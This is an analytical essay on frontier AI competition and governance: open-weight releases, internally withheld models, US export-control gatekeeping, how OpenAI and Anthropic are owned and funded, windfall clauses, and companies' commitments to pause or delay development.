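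Supporters of open models also want to keep a few companies from controlling AI. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, collected the arguments on both sides after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. It quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thought that closed systems controlling everyone's "digital diet" were a greater near-term danger than any imagined catastrophe from misuse of open ones. LeCun was writing about much weaker models, and his comparison is harder to defend now that a downloadable model can break into most of the programs on a demanding test.

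Open weights also spread power less evenly than people might expect. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, almost 90 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Organisations with enough hardware can run the model independently, while everyone else has to rent computers or buy access. Power is still far less concentrated than it would be if only the developers of frontier models could run them.

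One American advantage CSET listed was that much of the open AI community was in the United States and allied countries. The best open models are now Chinese, so an American who supported open weights for that reason alone should probably reconsider.

Open weights also lower prices, because several companies can host the same model and compete to run it cheaply. The effect on prices at the frontier seems modest so far. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Kimi K3 scores close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks at a slightly lower cost. Moonshot also attached a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Such a licence can limit competition between honest companies but won't deter criminals.

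CSET warns that companies may invest less in research if customers can use open models instead of paying. The lost revenue could also reduce racing, because it makes winning less valuable. In Gan's model, if cheap open models cut the prize for commercial leadership from half of the industry's value to a third, the pressure from that contest would also fall by a third. This benefit could disappear if open models also allowed more companies to join the race.

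The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can reverse it. When a company finds a new danger in a model that people can use only through an interface, it can change the safeguards for every user. After publishing the weights, it can only offer a safer version and hope that people switch. AISI calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A company that waits can still publish the weights later.

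How much this matters depends on what people can already download. Releasing another model adds little danger if an equally capable one is already available, and Moonshot's principle relies on similar reasoning. But Moonshot compares its models with the most capable closed models, so its principle sets no upper limit on what the models it releases can do. If closed models become able to help with something catastrophic, a company could follow the principle and still release a model with the same ability three months later. A limit based on what a model can do would prevent that, but a company that adopted one alone might have to stop releasing its best models while its rivals kept releasing theirs.

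Releasing a model's weights also narrows leads, by an amount that depends on who releases them. If Anthropic published the weights of its best model, its rivals could match it that day. When Moonshot publishes, Anthropic's lead over Moonshot stays the same, but the companies behind Moonshot catch up with Moonshot. They may also get help with building their next model, since Moonshot published parts of its infrastructure with Kimi K3, including tools for running AI agents at scale. The leader can then pause for as long as before without being overtaken, but more followers could overtake it if it paused for longer.

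### Model 2 and the dilemma of withholding

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes "Model 2", which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which the company had no plans to release. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many "exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release", according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz suggests other plausible reasons. Model 2 might be too specialised for customers or too dangerous to release, or Anthropic might not want to speed up its rivals.

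The model's scores are consistent with its being a specialised tool. On a general index it was only 1.5 points ahead, about a month's progress. Its lead was much larger on CoBench, which measures how often a model can diagnose the causes of problems that Anthropic has already solved. Model 2 diagnosed 62.8% and Mythos 5 diagnosed 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. General benchmarks may therefore understate how much an internal model helps its owner.

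Withholding such a model prevents rivals from buying it, testing it or training on its answers, and prevents criminals from misusing it. But Anthropic's staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for programming and generating data, so a model kept off the market can still help its developer compete. Withholding it may even increase the company's lead, because rivals don't get the same help.

Suppose Alder is four months ahead of Birch and has just released its best model. It then builds a better one for its own researchers, who work one and a half times as fast with it, and releases nothing for six months. In that time Alder makes as much progress as it would have made in nine months at its old speed. Birch makes six months of progress and releases everything it builds. Alder is now seven months ahead, but to the public Birch seems to be two months ahead.

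Birch might relax because it thinks it is winning, which would be safer for everyone. Or it might hurry because it guesses that Alder is hiding something. Governments and outside researchers would also be misled, and would have less time to prepare than they thought.

The example probably exaggerates what Model 2 could do. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believed that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two, and that figure includes help from all its models. Model 2 alone presumably contributed much less.

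Such estimates are hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic's judgement in February about automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommended a larger sample and more detailed answers. By August the company was less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Customers and academics start testing a public model within hours of its release, but they can't test an internal one.

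Anthropic includes internal models in its risk reports, which it expects to publish every three to six months. The public knows about Model 2 only because of this reporting. However, the August report described the situation on 15 July, and at the current pace of progress a company could build, use and replace a model between two reports.

Axios contrasted Anthropic with OpenAI, which was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. An analyst known as ChrisGPT speculated to Axios that if everyone else slowed down and Anthropic didn't pause internally, it would most likely be the first to build AI as capable as people in general. The contrast soon weakened, because by mid-September the public could use both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest hacking skills of any models Anthropic had released. OpenAI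 had delayed only Astra's release, and its researchers may have been using the model in the meantime.

Without releasing a model, a company can announce that it exists, publish its scores and let evaluators test it. Rivals then learn how far ahead the company is, which may make them hurry, but they don't get the model or its answers.

### Governments as gatekeepers

Since June 2026 the US government has taken part in some of these decisions. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first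 release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but after Anthropic lost its best models for 19 days, other companies may not feel free to refuse government requests.

The withdrawal was possible because Anthropic still controlled the models. No official could have withdrawn Kimi K3 once Moonshot had published its weights, even though the White House had accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips and copying Fable. According to RTHK's *Moonshot hits AI mark with Kimi K3 launch* (2026), Moonshot unveiled the model a month after the American withdrawal. It published the weights about a week before the new framework was due on 1 August.

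American controls on release therefore mainly affect companies that already offer their models only through an interface. A 30-day wait uses up between a fifth and a third of a three- to five-month lead over China in public models. It doesn't reduce the lead in development, because the company can keep working and use the model internally. The wait may also worsen the dilemma of withholding by adding a month in which only the company and the government have the model.

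Outsiders can't easily judge whether officials use this power well. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Without it, companies can hardly plan for the safety standards, and the public can't tell whether a delay is due to a real danger or a political dispute.

China may restrict releases too. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that help find flaws in software. The draft was open for public comment when Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. It isn't clear whether a general programming model with published weights would count as such a tool. If it did, the Chinese government could stop releases that American rules can't.

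## Funding and ownership

A company that holds back a model still has to pay for its computing power, which frontier projects order long before they use it. They raise the money by selling shares, borrowing, or getting it from a richer parent company, and whoever supplies it usually expects a profit.

Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, although Anthropic's customers can cut their own use fairly quickly. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) adds that if the company misses certain payments, it could default on other agreements and lose access to its computers.

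Anthropic could afford a 90-day delay. Mowshowitz put its funds at $131 billion in October, it expects to keep about $117 billion from selling shares in November, and it would continue selling its existing models during the delay. It might not be able to afford a two-year delay, and a smaller company that had spent its cash on chips might not survive one bad quarter. Raising money therefore helps a company wait, as long as it doesn't commit all of it to going faster.

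Few companies seem to plan for the cost of delaying a launch. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, recommends that before the board approves a launch, finance chiefs work out what a 90-day delay would cost, including its effect on staff pay and on forecasts to investors. Otherwise a company learns the cost of a delay only when its safety team wants one and its sales team has already promised delivery.

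Staff usually own shares in the company. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees held $232 billion of its shares when it joined the stock market. That averages about $44 million each, but if the total includes the founders' shares, the average for other employees is less than half that. A delay that lowered the share price by 10% would reduce the value of the employees' shares by $23 billion.

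### Five ways to own a project

A nonprofit has no owners and can't pay out profits, but it can control a company that does. A capped-profit company limits investors' returns to an agreed multiple of what they put in, and any profit above that goes elsewhere, for example to a controlling nonprofit. A public benefit corporation has ordinary shareholders but must balance their returns against wider interests. A purpose trust holds property to further a purpose rather than enrich anyone. A corporate division is part of a larger company and has no shareholders of its own.

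A project can combine these forms. OpenAI used to combine nonprofit control with capped profits, and Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with a purpose trust.

| Form | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can sue over the mission | Who gains from speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | The nonprofit's board, directly or through directors it appoints | Mainly the state attorney general | Investors and staff of any company it controls |
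| Capped profit | Whoever controls the company, since the cap gives nobody this power | Whoever the contracts allow | Investors and staff, until they reach the cap |
| Public benefit corporation | The directors, whom shareholders normally elect | Shareholders with a large enough holding | Shareholders and staff |
| Purpose trust | Directors chosen by the trust, if they have a majority | Whoever the trust agreement names | Not the trustees, if they own no shares |
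| Corporate division | The parent company | Nobody, unless the parent has made a binding promise | The parent's shareholders and the division's staff |

The duty of a public benefit corporation is hard to enforce. In Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, shareholders can sue over it only if they own at least 2% of the company. If its shares trade on an exchange, $2 million worth is enough, even if that is less than 2%. Members of the public can't sue over it. Courts also accept almost any balance of interests that informed directors with no personal stake could reasonably have chosen.

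Public benefit status is more useful as a defence. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis says a public benefit charter is meant to avoid the situation of Twitter's directors, who in 2022 could hardly refuse Elon Musk's very high offer, whatever they thought of him as an owner. The directors of an AI company could similarly cite this status to defend a costly delay. But it doesn't make them delay, and a company can give it up, as Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, quietly did in 2024.

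A profit cap can make investors less willing to take risks. Suppose an investor puts in $1 billion and can receive at most $100 billion. A careful strategy is certain to return $60 billion, while a reckless one has an even chance of returning $1 trillion or nothing. Without the cap, the reckless strategy returns $500 billion on average, and the investor will push for it. With the cap, the investor would receive only $50 billion on average from the reckless strategy, and so prefers the careful one. The cap makes no difference if the two strategies would return $10 billion and $40 billion, because both amounts are below it.

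### OpenAI, from nonprofit to benefit corporation

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its backers announced $1 billion in pledges, but OpenAI later reported receiving only about $130 million in donations, far too little for the models it wanted to train. In 2019 it set up a capped-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit, in which the first investors could make up to 100 times their money. OpenAI warned them that its mission came before profit and that it would be wise to think of their investment as something like a donation. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and much more later.

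On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its main power and dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had no seat on the board and almost no warning. It offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to go. Many had been about to sell shares at an $86 billion company valuation, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. The board appointed Emmett Shear, who had recently argued for slowing AI development, as interim chief executive. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

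The evidence is mixed on whether Altman's dismissal from OpenAI and his return show safety losing to money, as people often claim. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for OpenAI's new board and reported in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, among other complaints. On either account, the directors weren't ordering a delay. They had the legal right to replace the chief executive but couldn't, because the staff could have rebuilt much of the company at Microsoft.

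Investors soon pressed OpenAI to change its structure. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if the company didn't restructure within two years. That December, OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control, but it dropped the plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states.

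OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 abolished the profit caps and made the company a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest. The foundation still appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Under an agreement with the attorneys general, a committee of the foundation can halt a release, and the directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns when they decide questions of safety and security.

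This is formally a stricter duty than most public benefit corporations have, but nearly the same people sat on both boards at the time of the restructuring, so the foundation was largely supervising itself. The agreement might also change. If OpenAI's structure makes a stock-market listing difficult, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

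OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a listing in June 2026. In September, Altman ruled out listing that year, calling it an "ill-advised moment" given the concerns about AI safety, as Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. Companies also postpone listings to get a better price, so outsiders can't tell how much of the decision was about safety. The delay spares OpenAI a daily share price and quarterly public reports for a while, but it doesn't slow the company's research, and existing investors still want a return. It also doesn't end the competition between AI companies, which Altman described at a conference in November as a "race dynamic in the fog of war".

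### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic said in 2023 that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which did not yet elect most of the company's directors, would elect a growing share of them until it reached a majority. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't published the details.

The objection was sound at the time. According to Fortune, a supermajority of investors could still end the arrangement as late as June 2026. Since the listing, dissolving the trust has required approval from all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, so investors can no longer abolish it against the founders' wishes. The founders could still abolish it with enough support, which the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita told NPR might come from employees in a dispute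 over a delay.

The trust's majority on the board also depends on a director it cannot appoint or remove on its own. The trust elects three of the seven directors outright, and the founders effectively elect another three through their special share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee must consent to that person's appointment or removal, and Ortutay reports that the founders will probably control the committee. If the trust wanted to replace the chief executive and the founders disagreed, the outcome would depend on the seventh director.

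Anthropic's founders could keep their power even after most of them leave the company. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), their share lapses only when, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven have belonged to the group that holds it. If most of them can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. A split among the founders could therefore give outside investors influence that the arrangement normally denies them.

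Management normally decides on delays. Sharma points out that under Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and one other officer decide whether the company's risk assessments and plans are adequate. The board and the trust must also approve if the company relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI is already creating much of the risk. In other cases, the trust influences the company mainly through the directors it chooses.

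The trustees, the company and the founders can enforce the trust's terms, but in practice most outsiders would struggle to. To sue, a shareholder or group must have held at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year and must keep them throughout the lawsuit. Anthropic gave about 5% of the company, or 846.8 million shares, to a charitable fund, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. If two thirds of those carry ordinary votes, a 10% holding was worth around $100 billion at the closing price on 20 November. Amazon and Google each own more than a tenth of the company, but their shares don't carry general votes.

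Anthropic's trustees don't gain financially if the company moves faster. They include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Such trustees might be very good at spotting conflicts of interest but still have to rely on Anthropic's own researchers to judge whether a model is dangerous.

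The founders each held more than $20 billion in shares at the listing and have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Each would keep at least $4 billion, so they would still gain from a higher share price. The promise may not make them much more patient, because people who plan to do a lot of good with their money also have a reason to want more of it.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, before the banks took up extra shares. The previous record was $75 billion, set in June by SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In its filing, Anthropic warned buyers that it might delay a model, restrict access to it or never release it, and that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes.

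The filing is less direct about what happens when safety and profit conflict. Anthropic acknowledges its duty as a public benefit corporation to balance interests, but that duty doesn't put safety first. The company also told investors that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that capabilities may advance faster than it can develop safety measures. It warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI, as Nolan reported.

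Mowshowitz reads the filing as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Amodei sounded much firmer on the first day of trading, when he said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would not give in to business or political pressure.

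Lawyers write such filings partly to avoid promises that shareholders could sue over, which may explain some of the difference. But the warnings would also make it harder for investors to complain if the company slowed down. Investors still paid $83 a share, and the price closed at $88.91 on the second day. They may have accepted that safety could cost them money, or doubted that Anthropic would let it cost them much.

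Even though no investor can forbid a delay, shareholders without votes can discourage one by selling their shares, because a falling share price makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and to pay staff in shares. A listing clearly benefits outsiders by requiring the company to publish regular accounts. Gadinis expects listed companies to disclose more than the law requires in response to investors' questions.

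Some of Anthropic's shareholders are also its suppliers. Broadcom, for example, provides computing equipment, offers to help finance the rent, and bought about $1 billion of shares. Broadcom's new shares carry no general voting rights, but suppliers' contracts can determine when Anthropic may draw on promised money and what happens if it pays late. Zinner notes that holding these rights isn't evidence that a supplier has used them to apply pressure. The rights would matter most if Anthropic were short of money during a long delay.

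### Google DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence

Google DeepMind doesn't need to persuade outside investors, because its parent, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024 and can pay for DeepMind's computers. Alphabet can also overrule or replace DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, so they could support a long delay even if every other shareholder objected, or insist on a launch that Hassabis opposed.

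A division's promises usually last only as long as the parent company wants to keep them. DeepMind's founders saw this problem early. When Google bought the company in 2014, they obtained a ban on military uses of its technology and the promise of an ethics board. They then negotiated for years for more independence, including a legal structure like those charities use, but Google refused, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021. In 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group and relied on it more for products. In 2025, Google dropped its own public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

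Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. To avoid commercial pressure, the company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Without customers or launch dates, it could take as long over its research as its money allowed.

It still had investors, who had put in about $3 billion by April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. They will eventually want a product, or at least a chance to sell their shares at a profit. A company without revenue also depends on new investors whenever it runs short of money, and they can ask for evidence of progress. Meta, a rival with money of its own, tried to buy the company in 2025 and then hired its chief executive, Gross.

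By November 2025 Sutskever was less certain that the company should sell nothing until it reached its goal. He thought the work might take a long time, and he had come to see value in letting people experience powerful AI as it developed. The change may be sincere, since gradual release can reveal faults that a private laboratory would miss, but it would also suit investors.

### Sharing the prize

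The windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI, comes from *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues. Under one illustrative schedule, a firm gives away none of its profits below 0.1% of the world's annual output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of that output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

A promise to share very large profits costs a company little, because few companies have ever earned enough to owe anything under it, and those few would have owed less than 1% of their profits. In the race model, sharing the prize also makes teams more careful because it lowers the enmity between them.

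How much enmity falls depends on the size of the winner's profits. Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year and the winner's profits are $2.4 trillion, or 2% of that. The winner owes 1% of $1.08 trillion of its profits and 20% of another $1.2 trillion, for a total of about $251 billion, or a tenth of its profits. If its profits are $60 trillion, it owes 44% of them under the same schedule.

The table applies this to two teams that race only for money, with µ = 1, no information about capabilities, and an enmity of 1 before any sharing. As in the earlier example from Bova and colleagues, each team values donated money 60% as much as money it keeps.

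| Arrangement | Share given up | Enmity | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0% | 1 | 50% |
| Windfall clause, profits 2% of world output | 10% | 0.93 | 47% |
| Windfall clause, profits 50% of world output | 44% | 0.68 | 27% |
| Each team owns 30% of the other | 30% | 0.57 | 12.5% |

The clause has a substantial effect only if the winner dominates the world economy. Such a winner could avoid paying by spending the money before it counts as profit, moving to a friendlier country, or refusing to pay. A clause that took effect at lower profits would do more to reduce racing, but companies would be less willing to sign it.

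Owning part of a rival works better in this example because the loser receives money it can keep. Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic after the listing, so it would receive something if Anthropic won. But Anthropic has no similar stake in Google. Google also has a reason to want Anthropic to beat OpenAI. If all the leading companies bought large stakes in each other, competition authorities would probably object, since firms that share profits have less reason to compete on price.

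The charitable stakes at OpenAI and Anthropic resemble a windfall clause that applies from the first dollar, but they are easier to enforce because the charities already hold the shares. They affect the race only as far as rivals value what the charities do with the money. No windfall clause would help much with a rival that wants power more than profit, or that mainly fears what another winner would do.

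### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can oppose rushing as well as encourage it, but owning shares can make them reluctant to speak out. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and the company dropped the terms.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

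The researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being faulted for communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, in the wrong way, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The researchers may have broken a rule while doing something useful for safety. Anyone judging the case would need to see the policies, the messages to METR and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff. Whoever was right, colleagues who aren't sure what they can safely tell an evaluator will probably say less, and the evaluator may not notice what is missing.

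The foundation's control of OpenAI and the company's public purpose determine who appoints the directors and what the directors must consider, but they give researchers little protection against dismissal. A researcher who disagrees with a manager depends on employment law, whistleblower protections, and the directors' willingness to hear about the disagreement.

### Has any structure slowed a company down?

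There is no well-documented case of a nonprofit board, profit cap or trust making a leading AI company hold back against the interests of the people who owned or ran it. OpenAI's board didn't dismiss Altman to slow the company down, and the dismissal was reversed. The attorneys general did get OpenAI to keep its nonprofit in control, against the wishes of some investors, but this affected who ran the company rather than how fast it worked.

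Companies have accepted delays that cost them money. In the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT made OpenAI famous, Anthropic had an early version of Claude, which it used for safety research instead of releasing. The founders controlled the company and made that choice before the trust existed. Anthropic's managers apparently also made the later decision to delay Mythos.

Founders' control can therefore protect a delay from impatient investors if the founders want one. The trust and OpenAI's foundation are supposed to make a delay possible when the founders don't, but neither has publicly ordered one over a chief executive's objections. A trustee's private warning might have changed a decision without outsiders hearing of it. Directors may also choose a more cautious chief executive, which would leave no conflict to observe.

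The events at OpenAI in 2023 suggest that a board ordering a halt to a launch might face staff with millions of dollars each in shares, competitors ready to hire them, and customers who could quickly switch to another model. The board would have a better chance if it had set aside money for the delay and explained its reasons to staff beforehand, whereas OpenAI's directors had given their staff only a vague statement about candour.

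## One company's promise to stop

A board can delay a launch more easily if the company promised beforehand that it would. Staff and investors knew about the possibility when they joined or bought shares, and the directors can cite a published rule as well as their own judgement. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published promises to stop or slow down in certain circumstances, and each has since backed away from one of its promises.

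A company's commitment can be unilateral, binding it whatever its rivals do, or conditional on what they do, as in "we will slow down if you do". Either kind needs a trigger, the event that brings the promise into force, such as a model passing a particular test of hacking skill.

Which kind of promise works better depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, Birch hurries even if Alder promises to be careful whatever happens. If Alder instead promises to be careful only as long as Birch is, and can respond quickly, hurrying soon leaves Birch with 1 point instead of 3, so care is the better choice. In the stag hunt, hurrying past a careful rival scores only 2, so the unilateral promise is enough.

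Conditional promises can also fail. If Alder and Birch each promise to slow down once the other has, both can continue at full speed forever without breaking their promises. Whether such promises work depends largely on what each company does while it can't tell what the other is doing.

For Birch to believe Alder's promise, it needs a clear condition, someone who can check that condition, and a penalty for breaking the promise. Suppose Alder promises to stop training if its model completes more than half of a named set of hacking tasks. An outside tester will run the tasks, and Alder will forfeit $10 billion if it keeps training past that point. Birch can believe this if continuing is worth less than $10 billion to Alder. If a breach has only a 50% chance of being noticed, the expected penalty falls to $5 billion, and Birch can believe the promise only if continuing is worth less than that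 to Alder.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

The best-known promise of this kind is in the Charter that OpenAI published in 2018. OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

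In the race model, a team that would gladly help a careful winner has almost no enmity towards that winner, so it has little reason to cut safety to win the race itself. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) presents the clause as a safeguard, alongside the now-abolished cap on investors' returns, in a structure meant to give the company good incentives.

The status of the clause is now unclear. In April, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out new principles for OpenAI without repeating the promise. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further, but that doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing with anyone. Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside. Yet Altman didn't withdraw the Charter or even mention it, and it was still on OpenAI's website in June.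 Altman also promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but didn't say whether this one had changed.

If OpenAI still intends to keep its promise, Anthropic would be an obvious candidate for its help but would have trouble qualifying. OpenAI would first have to forecast Anthropic's chance of success, which depends partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released.

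OpenAI would probably also be close to AGI itself. If two companies advance at the same speed and one is four months ahead, the leader's chance of success within two years passes 50% only four months before the follower's does. After that, the follower can argue that it is close too and no longer has a reason to stand aside. When Anthropic and OpenAI were level in October 2026, there was almost no gap between the two dates.

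OpenAI's promise gives no test for whether a project is "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", and OpenAI would be the judge. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring would be enough reason for OpenAI to refuse to assist Anthropic, and a company that believes it is the safest can find a reason to refuse any other. Assistance would also require an agreement between the two companies, which competition authorities might want to examine.

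A rival could perhaps satisfy the clause if it were a year or more ahead, let OpenAI examine its best models, and had an excellent reputation for safety. Even then, OpenAI would have to agree that the rival qualified. If OpenAI refused, no outsider could show that it had broken its promise.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original promise depended on its own models, which made it easier to apply. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required more capable models to have stronger safeguards, grouped into AI Safety Levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, in which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their development outpaced the company's ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. The commitment covered both development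 and deployment, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

Parts of the policy were precise enough for the company to tell when it had broken them. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). A 
vague promise to "take safety seriously" would not have exposed that delay as a breach. But Anthropic could also change the rules, and it extended the interval to six months, saying that rushing made the tests worse.

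In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected to that standard. The change may have been sensible, but it's hard to rely on a rule that a company can relax just before it has to comply.

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026), Anthropic began separating what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. It does promise to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

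In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one. Anthropic's rule, which formalizes the case for leading, is then to delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

In the second case, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make a strong argument that the model is safe. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can. It also promises to make a significant effort to adopt any clearly better safeguard that a competitor uses, if the cost is comparable, but it does not promise to delay in order to do so.

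The promise doesn't cover the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or hasn't shown that it is careful. In that case, Anthropic must keep its existing protections in place but hasn't promised to delay. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

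Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some conclude that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Many now expect Anthropic to make some effort, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

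Anthropic is right that a lone pause achieves much less than a joint one, as in Gan's model. But it had competitors in 2023 too, and the promise was valuable mainly because it would hold once keeping it hurt the company. Withdrawing it before that point removed most of this value.

The old promise already had exceptions. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. From 2024, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. This exception therefore predates version 3, contrary to what some critics think, but it now shapes the whole policy.

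In exchange, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It must admit when its models pose a significant risk, even if they add little to the risk from rivals' models. If it relies on that comparison to justify going ahead, it must describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. It must also get an outside review whenever a report on a highly capable model leaves out important evidence. Outsiders can check most of this more easily than they could check the old promise, but accurately disclosing a danger doesn't prevent a company from going ahead.

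Anthropic (2026) lists four revisions to its policy between February and July. In the first, it clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it. On 30 November it used some of that freedom, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have expected a short pause, or taken it as a hint of how good the unreleased models were.

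The company paused at least its releases, even though it had dropped its promise to pause. Pausing training would have reduced its lead more. Rivals couldn't have planned around the pause, because no published rule gave them reason to expect it.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: making biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself. A model with "High" ability in any of these needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability also needs them during development. The aim is to prevent severe harm, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

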